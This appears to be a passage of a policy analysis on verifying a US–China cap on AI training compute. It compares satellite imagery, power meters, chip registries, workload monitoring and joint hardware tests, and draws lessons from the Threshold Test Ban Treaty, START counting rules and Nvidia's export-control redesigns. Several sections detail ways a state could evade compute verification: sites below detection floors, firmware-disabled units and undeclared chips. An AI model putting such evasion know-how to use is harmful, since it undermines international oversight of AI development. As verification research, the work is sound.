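Announced capacity is no more reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that Envision has built 120 megawatts at Galaxy and plans up to 800 megawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2027. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports a "planned total capacity" of 2 gigawatts for the same campus and says the campus can support a million GPUs. If a million GPUs shared 800 megawatts, each would get 0.8 kilowatts, about half of what a 910C needs with its share of the network.

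If the parties used power at all, they would do best to limit IT load and measure it where electricity enters the computer halls. Meters there would record power from any source and exclude the power used for cooling, but each side would have to let the other install or inspect them.

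## What each side could observe

Besides using meters inside computer halls, each side could check a cap by studying satellite images of the other's data centers, collecting sales records, counting the chips in a building, testing a sample of them or monitoring the work they do. In the table, an arrow leads from what a method shows directly to what inspectors would have to infer. "Direct" means they would not have to infer anything.

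| Unit | Satellite images | Power data | Supply records | On-site counting | Sample testing of chips | Monitoring of workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Cooling equipment → maximum IT load | Power draw (direct) | Chips sold → draw if all of them run | Chips and servers → maximum draw | Draw per system → site's maximum draw | Chip activity → expected draw |
| Chip count | Cooling equipment → IT load → chips, given the model | Power draw → chips, given the model | Chips shipped → chips still in use | Number of chips (direct) | Chip model, but not the number | Chips at work → total, including idle chips |
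| Logic die area | Cooling equipment → chips → area | Power draw → chips → area | Wafers processed → area in working chips | Chips → area | Area per chip → fleet total | Nothing useful |
| Memory | Cooling equipment → chips → memory | Power draw → chips → memory | Memory stacks shipped → memory in use | Chips → memory | Capacity and bandwidth per chip → fleet total | Memory in use → installed memory |
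| Links and cluster size | Buildings on a site → largest possible cluster | Power draw → largest possible cluster | Switches sold → possible cluster sizes | Cabling and chips per domain (direct) | Speed per link → fleet total | Traffic → chips working together |
| Peak speed | Cooling equipment → chips → speed | Power draw → chips → speed | Chips shipped → speed | Chips → speed | Speed per chip → fleet total | Delivered speed → peak speed |
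| Training operations | Cooling equipment → most the site could perform | Energy used → most it could have performed | Chips shipped → most the fleet could perform | Chips → most the site could perform | Speed per chip → a more exact maximum | Model size and tokens → operations in the run |

Power is the easiest unit to observe from far away, because large sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. But power also requires the most conversion to estimate training throughput.

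Training operations are closest to what a cap is meant to limit, but only workload monitoring can show how many a site performed. Most of the methods give only the maximum it could have performed.

The maximum is still useful for deciding which facilities to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes monitoring only facilities large enough for a prohibited run. It warns that distributed training weakens this filter, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

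### Finding data centers from a distance

Public sources reveal much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 15 percent understates what satellites could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

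Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could track new chips reliably because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. They cite TSMC, the lithography company ASML and the three leading memory manufacturers, all based outside mainland China. The argument is convincing for Nvidia but weaker for Huawei, which relies on SMIC and increasingly on Chinese memory. American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not examine how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

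One estimate puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. It comes from one open research project, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling explains the difference, because a 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 0.1-megawatt facility fits in a 12-meter container. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

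The 10-megawatt floor depends on heat, so it should be about the same for either company's chips, but the computing power that fits below it differs. The table uses the power per installed chip from the previous section and an assumed training speed of 40 percent of peak BF16 speed at both sites.

| Site with 10 MW of IT load | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 5,000 | about 6,500 |
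| H100-equivalents (FP16) | 12,600 | 5,100 |
| Time to perform 10^24 operations | 2.3 days | 5.8 days |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 233 days | 575 days |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8 megawatts if it used Nvidia B200s and 20 megawatts if it used Ascend 910Cs. Satellites would probably find the Ascend site but could miss the Nvidia one. If each country used only its own chips, China would get less assurance from satellite images than the United States would.

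How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. With either chip, a site just below the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations per run in less than a week, but would need more than six years to perform 10^27. That smallest detectable size is about 600 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters.

Electricity records help only a little. A utility can easily identify a customer that draws 10 megawatts around the clock, but that customer could be a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine instead of a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Electricity records are most useful in combination with satellite images, and a foreign inspector can see the records only if the other state cooperates.

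All of these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider this range very uncertain. The range includes the entire Ascend reference fleet, at about 79,000 H100-equivalents. That fleet would be harder to hide than the range suggests, because it needs about 155 megawatts, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for that much computing power. Even so, neither side could be as confident about the other's national total as about the count at a declared site.

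### Counting and tracking chips

Counting gives more certainty because inspectors can compare what they find with a declaration. In the system Scher and Thiergart describe, each state would list its AI data centers and enter the chips in a registry. Inspectors would visit and check the unique identifiers of a random sample of chips. Between visits, cameras and checks at the entrances would confirm that nobody had moved the chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such inspections within a year, given enough political will, and they note that nuclear treaties have used similar monitoring.

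The sample can be fairly small. If a share f of the chips does not match the registry and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one mismatch is:

**Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1 percent of the chips are missing or of the wrong model, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 0.1 percent, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so inspectors could check 320,000 910Cs with about the same effort as the 100,000 B200s they match in peak speed. Sampling cannot reveal chips in undeclared buildings.

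Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and each delay would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. A secret key inside the chip would prove which chip had answered. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this system would take two to four years to develop, and they doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

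### Checking what the chips did

A cap on training operations requires evidence of what the chips did as well as how many there are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and information from people, such as whistleblowers and employees whom inspectors interview. Information from people can support a cap in any unit, but nobody can predict how many would speak up.

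Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, because a chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. But inspectors would have to trust the chip maker, which usually decides what system software its chips will accept. American inspectors would be relying on Huawei, and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current security features could withstand an attack by a state. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

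Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides could examine them before installation. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and other sensors would record power use. A tap on the ordinary network is fairly easy to install but misses the traffic inside a scale-up domain. To record that traffic, engineers would have to modify hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the chip, so they would need help from Nvidia or Huawei.

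Inspectors could also re-run random segments of a declared training run on a computer cluster that both sides trusted, and check that the results approximately matched. The operator would have to supply its code, its data and saved copies of the model. The inspectors would control the machines, but the operator would control what information left the cluster in order to protect this material.

Re-running a segment of training is harder when the two sides use different chips. A segment trained on Ascend chips would be easiest to repeat on Ascend chips, but American inspectors might suspect that Huawei had built hidden functions into them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the inspectors' own chips. The inspectors could also run a small number of the other side's chips in machines whose other parts they trusted. Simulating the chips in software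 would be impractical except for tiny tests, because it costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real hardware.

Re-running confirms that the declared work took place but cannot rule out other work. For that, inspectors would need to account for nearly all of the time the chips were available:

**Unexplained chip-hours = installed chip-hours − verified work − verified idle time**

Each reference fleet provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At 40 percent of peak BF16 speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations on the Nvidia fleet or 4 × 10^24 on the Ascend fleet. Both exceed the MIRI draft's limit, so a treaty with such a low limit would need much more precise monitoring than one with a limit of 10^27. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that external devices are best suited to agreements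 that can tolerate a significant margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart favor another check that does not require access to code. A bandwidth restriction like the one in the MIRI draft would apply between groups of about 128 chips, and inspectors would confirm it by examining the cables and installing cameras. Nvidia's 72-chip rack would fit within one group, but Huawei would have to divide a CloudMatrix 384 into three groups.

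Inspectors can use satellite images, power meters and on-site counts with little help from the chip maker beyond a list of models and identifiers. They need much more help to use supply records, reports from the chips themselves and taps on the fastest links. A cap that inspectors can check by counting would therefore give Nvidia and Huawei less opportunity to obstruct verification.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

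Inspectors who measured power would face a problem that the United States and the Soviet Union encountered in nuclear arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974 and observed from 1976, limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States planned to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves it recorded abroad. But an explosion in Nevada produced weaker waves at a distance than an equally large one at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbed more of the waves' energy.

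Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the relationship between seismic magnitude and yield for large explosions in Nevada:

**log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95**

An analyst had to subtract a correction for the difference in geology before using this formula for a Soviet test. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, and their estimated yield depends heavily on the correction chosen.

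| Correction | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 150 kilotons |

American officials had good reason to expect a large correction. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the government's scientific advisers nevertheless recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields. As a result, Soviet tests near the limit looked like violations, and the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s.

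Some critics thought the accusations were justified. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any correction an educated guess and argued that the pattern of tests at one Soviet site pointed to cheating. But Evernden and Marsh checked the correction in two independent ways. They used the strength of waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which the hot rock barely affected, and the travel times of waves through the Earth's interior. Both methods supported a correction of about 0.45. Their best estimates for a few tests were still slightly above 150 kilotons, which might have reflected a small error in the formula.

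In 1988 the two governments finally agreed to measure explosions together. They exploded one device in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and experts from both countries took measurements at both sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten meters from the device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortened indicated the yield.

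The direct measurement was not clearly better than the seismic one. Van der Vink and Paine report that the CORRTEX measurement of the Nevada explosion was 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the estimate from distant Soviet seismic stations was 140. The Soviet news agency TASS said 140 was the planned yield. Both results were within the methods' margins of error. The experiment was probably more valuable for what each side learned about the other's site. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, that his team had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before. The treaty entered the final stage of ratification two years later, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making that possible.

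Analysts can misread a data center's power in megawatts the same way they can misread a seismic magnitude. An American analyst who assumed that Horinger was as efficient as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 2.5, and China could appear to violate a cap that it was obeying. A Chinese analyst who assumed that Colossus 2 was only as efficient as Horinger would underestimate Colossus 2's capacity by more than half.

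More measurements do not necessarily correct such an error. Van der Vink and Paine distinguish random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which push every estimate in the same direction. If each of several independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, combining Z of them reduces the random uncertainty to:

**Combined uncertainty factor = K^(1/√Z)**

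Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But estimates of a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, substation and electricity use would all be wrong if they relied on the same mistaken figure for the chips' efficiency, and only measuring the chips could correct that.

### A joint test of accelerators

The equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be a joint test of complete systems, such as an NVL72 rack and a CloudMatrix 384. Each side would randomly choose one of the other's installed systems, and engineers from both countries would measure both systems with their own instruments. Testing single chips would be cheaper but would not measure the network that connects them.

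| Measurement | Uncertainty it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Peak speed in each number format | Differences between published ratings, such as 13.5 and 15 petaFLOPs per second for similar Nvidia chips in FP4 |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | Whether the chip has the memory its maker lists |
| Speed of links inside and outside the domain | Whether Huawei's figures count one direction or both |
| Power draw, idle and at full load | SemiAnalysis's outside estimate of CloudMatrix's power use |
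| Speed on an agreed training job | Whether Ascend and Nvidia chips achieve similar utilization |
| Die area and memory stacks in an opened sample | Nvidia's unpublished die size and the type of memory in Huawei's chips |

The power measurement would be most useful for remote monitoring, because it would supply the missing figure needed to convert megawatts into a number of chips. Inspectors should also record how power draw changes during training and inference. Scher and Thiergart propose using such a record as a baseline. Inspectors would review the code once while measuring the chips, and afterwards check only that the power draw still matched the record.

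The training job would have to run for several weeks for failures to affect the result. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a CloudMatrix 384 would have about five interruptions in a month and an NVL72 about one. The result would still depend on the software each side supplied.

One joint test would not be enough for the life of a treaty. The rock at the Nevada test site stayed the same from one nuclear explosion to the next, but Huawei plans several new chips by the end of 2027, and each would need its own measurements. The parties would still have to negotiate how to turn the results into ratings.

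They should also agree on a schedule before the cap takes effect. The test ban's original protocol required the two sides to exchange calibration data only after ratification, so they did not exchange any until 1988, 12 years after they began observing the limit. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials welcomed the long dispute over measurement because it delayed a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had funded seismic research in the Soviet Union, but a former Pentagon official described the same motive. A compute treaty could reduce the incentive to delay by setting provisional conversion factors that apply until the joint tests are complete.

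## Designing chips around the rule

New chips would need new ratings partly because manufacturers design chips with the ratings in mind. The best evidence is the history of American export controls. Between 2022 and 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted three combinations of speed, links and memory, and Nvidia redesigned its chips for China after each restriction.

### From the A800 to the H20

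Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and its links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but not connections to memory. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists it with the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and describes its slower links, which run at 400 gigabytes per second, as the only difference. Fortune (2023) called the change a clever tweak followed by a new label, made when the controls threatened hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia's revenue. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

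| Chip | BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989§ | 15,824§ | 900§ | 3.35§ |
| H800 | 989§ | 15,824§ | 400 | 3.35§ |
| H20 | 148§ | 2,368§ | 900§ | 4.0§ |

§ marks commonly cited figures that a negotiator would want to check against Nvidia's data sheets.

The slower links did little to reduce training speed. In the earlier example of eight chips training a 72-billion-parameter model, each chip sends about 75 gigabytes for every 8,192 tokens. An A100 would spend 3.55 seconds on arithmetic and 0.25 seconds sending data. An A800 would spend the same time on arithmetic but 0.375 seconds sending, making it about 3 percent slower. The H800 would be about 14 percent slower than the H100, because faster arithmetic makes sending a larger share of the total time. Developers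 can reduce both losses by sending data while the chips calculate.

The H800 also lost nearly all its 64-bit arithmetic speed, which scientific simulations use but AI training does not. Lenovo Press lists 0.8 teraFLOPs per second for the add-in card version, compared with a commonly cited 26 for the equivalent H100. An older export rule may explain the cut, because it is based on the total 64-bit speed of a computer's chips.

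A year later BIS concluded that chips outside its controls could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link test in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a license, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded that. In the notice announcing this change, BIS also told one commenter that it was keeping the link test, but the new control text for these chips does not contain one.

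BIS also added tests based on performance density. Data center chips needed a full license if they had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Less powerful chips needed only advance notice to BIS, which then had 25 days to object. The notice requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

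Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both of the lower tests. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 percent short of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9 if its die is the same size as the H100's. Nvidia cut arithmetic speed by 85 percent from the H100's but kept the full link speed and increased the memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, this makes the H20 faster than an H100 on any work that needs fewer than about 44 operations per byte, including writing answers for small numbers of users.

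In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. NBC Los Angeles reported in May that the requirement was still in force and that Nvidia had responded to each new restriction with a downgraded chip. The next one was the RTX 6000D, which had 1,398 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth according to press reports, just below a reported threshold of 1,400. In January 2026 BIS published a rule that combined TPP with memory bandwidth.

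### When a redesign pays

A treaty party would gain from a redesign if the redesign reduced the counted amount more than it reduced useful work:

**Gain from a redesign = (T′ ÷ T) ÷ (M′ ÷ M)**

T is the chip's useful throughput and M is its counted amount, both before the change, and T′ and M′ are their values afterwards. A gain of 2 means a state could do twice as much work under the same cap. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's export chips, as if a treaty had capped the total of each unit.

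| Redesign | Unit capped | Count after ÷ before | Work after ÷ before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to A800, training | Link bandwidth | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| H100 to H800, training | Link bandwidth | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| H100 to H20, large-batch training | TPP | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| H100 to H20, writing one token at a time | TPP | 0.15 | 1.19 | 8.0 |

The H20 would give a state no advantage under a TPP cap meant to limit large-batch training, although it is often cited as a successful workaround. It would be a very effective workaround if the parties wanted the cap to limit inference. Link bandwidth is a poor unit for either purpose, because designers can cut it substantially and lose little performance.

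Designers can also change formats, package sizes or which parts of a chip are active. The next table shows how four such changes would affect other units.

| Design change | Chip count | Logic area | TPP | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add FP8 at twice the BF16 speed | None | Small increase | None | None | Little change |
| Speed up sparse arithmetic only | None | Small increase | None | None | Little change |
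| Split one chip into 26 | 26 times as many | About the same | About the same | About the same | Some increase |
| Switch off half the arithmetic units | None | None | Halved | None | Lower while they are off |

A cap on the operations in a training run does not depend on chip ratings, so splitting chips or switching off features would not affect the count. It still needs rules for number formats and sparsity.

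### Shorter number formats

A number format with half as many bits that runs twice as fast leaves a chip's TPP unchanged. The A800, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 in FP16, INT8 and INT4. If a designer added FP8 to a chip that had only BF16, the speed gain could approach a factor of 2 on paper.

A treaty could close this gap by rating each chip at its fastest dense speed in any format, with no discount for short formats. But the B200 would then count as 10,000 teraFLOPs per second because of FP4, while the 910C would count as about 1,500 because of INT8. If both sides trained in BF16, the efficiency gap would be 0.48, so the treaty would count speed that owners of Nvidia chips were not using. If the Nvidia side did most of its work in NVFP4, and each NVFP4 operation were worth about 0.7 of a BF16 operation, the gap would be about 0.9. The rule is therefore reasonably fair only if the Nvidia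 side trains in four bits.

The definition of bit length also needs care. In 2022 BIS defined it as the longest input or output of an operation. Read literally, that would double the A800's score to 9,984 when the chip multiplied 16-bit numbers and produced a 32-bit result. But the rule's own example scored 300 teraFLOPs at 16 bits as 4,800, using a bit length of 16. The 2023 definition removed this ambiguity.

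### Sparsity

Chips can save work by skipping zeros. In 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four neighboring parameters are zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with their positions. It picks out the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. Manufacturers count all four, so the advertised speed doubles even though the chip does no more arithmetic per second.

This is why Lenovo Press gives the A800 two FP16 speeds, 312 and 624 teraFLOPs per second. Its table for the H800 card lists only the higher, sparse speed, 1,513, with an asterisk. The dense speed is half that, about 757. An inspector who missed the asterisk would calculate a TPP of about 24,200 instead of 12,100.

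Few parameters in an ordinary model are exactly zero, so developers must set half of them to zero to use this feature, which can make the model worse. BIS has therefore counted only dense speed since 2022. A treaty should start from the same rule, but designers could exploit it if sparse training improved. For example, a chip with 500 teraFLOPs per second of dense speed and 2,000 of sparse speed would have a 16-bit TPP of 8,000. If developers learned to train with three-quarters of the parameters at zero, the chip could do up to four times the work its rating implied.

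The parties could instead count the higher of a chip's dense speed and half its advertised sparse speed. The A800 would still count as 312, while the hypothetical chip would count as 1,000. That would reduce the possible gain from 4 to 2, but it would also count sparse speed that owners used only to run finished models.

A treaty that caps training operations has to specify whether zeros count as parameters. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run. If half the parameters had been zero and the treaty ignored them, the count would have been half that. Counting the zeros is simpler and doesn't require inspecting the parameters, but it overstates how much arithmetic the chips performed.

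### Smaller packages

A per-chip threshold gives manufacturers a reason to divide a large chip into smaller ones. A B200 has a TPP of 40,000. Nine chips, each with a ninth of its speed, would have a TPP of about 4,440 each, below a threshold of 4,800, but together they would match the B200.

BIS added the density test to prevent this. Dividing a chip reduces its speed and area in the same proportion, so each piece keeps the B200's density of about 24, far above 5.92. To avoid the test, each piece would need a TPP below 1,600, so the chip would have to be divided into 26 pieces instead of nine. All 26 would need packaging and links, and sending data between them would take time and power. An American official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the target as "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer connects many small chips.

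According to CSET, BIS adds up the TPP of a whole circuit board but doesn't combine boards. Nvidia and Huawei both join many boards into one scale-up domain. A treaty could add up the TPP of the whole domain, but inspectors would then have to check the cabling as well as the chips.

Lower thresholds also cover more ordinary products. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip was above that limit, and Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D for China with a commonly cited TPP of 4,707. About 8.5 of these have the same total TPP as one B200. Gaming chips can still be installed in data centers, so a treaty should count every accelerator there, however it is marketed. Under that rule, if a state replaced each of 100,000 B200s with 26 small chips, inspectors would have to list 2.6 million chips instead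 of 100,000.

For the candidate units, splitting hardware into smaller chips matters mainly when a treaty exempts small chips. Splitting hardly changes the total TPP, die area or memory, though it sharply raises the chip count.

### Disabled features

Manufacturers often sell the same design with different parts switched off. BIS anticipated this in 2022 by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted link speed. Nvidia responded that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to The Express Tribune.

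The difference between a setting and a permanent change would matter even more under a treaty. Suppose a state had a limit of 250 exaFLOPs per second and owned B200-class chips with half their arithmetic units switched off in firmware, the software built into a chip. It could declare 200,000 of these chips and stay within the limit. If a later update switched the units back on, the fleet would reach 500 exaFLOPs per second with no new chips.

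One solution is to rate each chip at the highest speed its silicon could reach with everything switched on. This would penalize chips with real defects, as a cap on die area would. CSET notes that a die can have a higher TPP before packaging than after, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging. If a design has 25 cores and only 20 work, counting all 25 would charge 25 percent more performance against the owner's allowance than the chip can deliver.

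The rule would have an even larger effect on China's Nvidia chips. If the H20 uses the H100's die, as is commonly reported, each one would count as a full H100 instead of 0.15 of one. ChinaTalk's estimate of nearly 1.5 million H20s in China would then count as almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 224,000.

A better rule would accept a lower rating only if the manufacturer had physically disabled parts of the chip and inspectors had confirmed this on sample chips. Features disabled only in firmware should count in full. Manufacturers can disable a circuit physically by burning fuses in the silicon so that software cannot reconnect it. Confirming that the change is permanent might require the chip's design files, which neither Nvidia nor Huawei would hand over willingly.

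### Thresholds and fleet totals

Several of Nvidia's products for China came remarkably close to a legal threshold.

| Chip | Quantity | Chip's figure | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 98.7% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,707 | 4,800 | 98.1% |
| RTX 6000D | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,398 | 1,400 | 99.9% |
| A800 | Link speed (GB/s) | 400 | 600 | 67% |

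The figures for the first three chips are commonly cited, and other features of each chip also affected its legal status. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect when a tiny change in a chip's rating determines whether a company can sell it.

A limit on the fleet's total largely removes this incentive. If the owner of the Nvidia reference fleet, which totals 4 billion TPP, reduced every chip's TPP by two points, that would free 200,000 points, enough for five more B200s. Under a per-chip threshold, the same two points could determine whether a chip is prohibited or unrestricted.

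The disadvantage of a total is that it requires a complete inventory. A customs officer can apply a threshold to one shipment without knowing what else the buyer owns. To check a total, inspectors must find every chip and count it only once. If they missed 5 percent of a 4-billion-TPP fleet, the owner would have an extra 200 million TPP, equivalent to 5,000 B200s or about 16,000 910Cs.

Exempting small chips would make the inventory easier, but it would bring back a per-chip threshold that designers could stay under. If the treaty ignored any chip with a TPP below 1,600, a state could match the Nvidia reference fleet with 2.5 million chips rated at 1,599. Exempting small sites would be safer. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, so a state would need about 15,800 sites to assemble the same total, and the draft would still forbid those sites from working together.

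### Chips that are not for export

Export controls probably show how a rating would influence chip designers, but they are a weaker guide to what a treaty party would do in secret. Nvidia wanted to sell its chips to China, so it had to publish specifications that attracted customers and satisfied American officials. BIS relies on such published specifications, taking a chip's speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A state that builds chips for its own data centers does not have to publish any. If it declared 780 teraFLOPs per second for a chip that could perform 1,000, it would have 28 percent more computing power than the treaty allowed.

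China would also have less reason than Nvidia to weaken a chip. Nvidia gave up most of the H100's arithmetic speed to avoid losing Chinese sales. China has too few advanced chips, and would waste scarce silicon if it disabled working parts to lower their rating. It would have more reason to add formats or leave a feature out of its declaration than to do this. Manufacturing limits can also lower a chip's score, as they probably did for the Ascend 950DT, so a low score would not prove bad faith.

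Nearly all of this evidence comes from one American company, so we can learn little from it about how openly Huawei would describe its chips to foreign inspectors. Even the factory that makes a chip may not know how fast the chip is. CSET reports that contract manufacturers cannot calculate TPP from a customer's design files and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore told them to ask more questions about any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

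Treaty parties could discourage secrecy by giving any undocumented chip a high default rating. For example, they could assume that it performs as many operations per square millimeter as a B200. A chip the size of the 910C would then count as about 2,000 teraFLOPs per second instead of 780, so Huawei would have a strong reason to document it. The rule would also overstate the performance of chips whose manufacturer withheld specifications to protect trade secrets, and it would still depend on inspectors finding the chips.

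## Agreed ratings for each chip type

A default rating for undocumented chips makes sense only if documented chips have ratings of their own. The two governments could negotiate a table that gives each type of accelerator a fixed number of points. Inspectors would count the chips of each type, multiply by the rating and add up the results:

**Counted capacity = sum over all types of (number of chips × rating)**

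Most of the difficult work would then happen once per chip type. Engineers from both sides would measure a few systems, and negotiators would agree on a rating. An inspector at a data center would need to know only the model and number of chips, and would not have to judge how good their software was or whether they were busy.

The table would need more rows than the reference fleets suggest. ChinaTalk estimates that four smaller Chinese suppliers (Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon) have sold about a million accelerators between them, each equivalent to 0.13 to 0.26 of an H100 on average. It left out some even smaller makers because it could not find their chips' specifications.

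Arms-control treaties have used counting rules like this for about a century, often with agreed values that differed widely from the real ones.

### START I

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries, so the parties assigned a number to each missile type. Every Soviet heavy missile, for example, counted as ten warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* describes a warhead in this system as "not a physical object, but a unit of account". A side could load fewer warheads than a missile's assigned number but not more, and inspectors could check.

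According to the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis attributes the different values to the smaller loads of Soviet bombers and to compromises in the negotiations, and calculates that the rule could leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted.

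These errors were large but almost equal, because both sides' bombers counted at half their maximum load. A compute treaty could tolerate the same kind of error. If a table rated every chip at half its true speed, the totals would be wrong but the balance between the two fleets would not change, because fairness depends only on the ratios between the ratings.

The discount gave both sides a reason to put more weapons on bombers. START I limited this by applying the low values only to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the full number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A separate limit of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads stopped either side from using its whole allowance on ballistic missiles.

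### New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Fifty bombers would therefore count as 50 warheads toward the limit but could carry 800 to 1,000.

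The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two reasons. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero and missed the weapons stored nearby. Bombers are also too slow for a surprise first strike, so the negotiators considered them stabilizing and were willing to count fewer weapons per bomber than it could carry.

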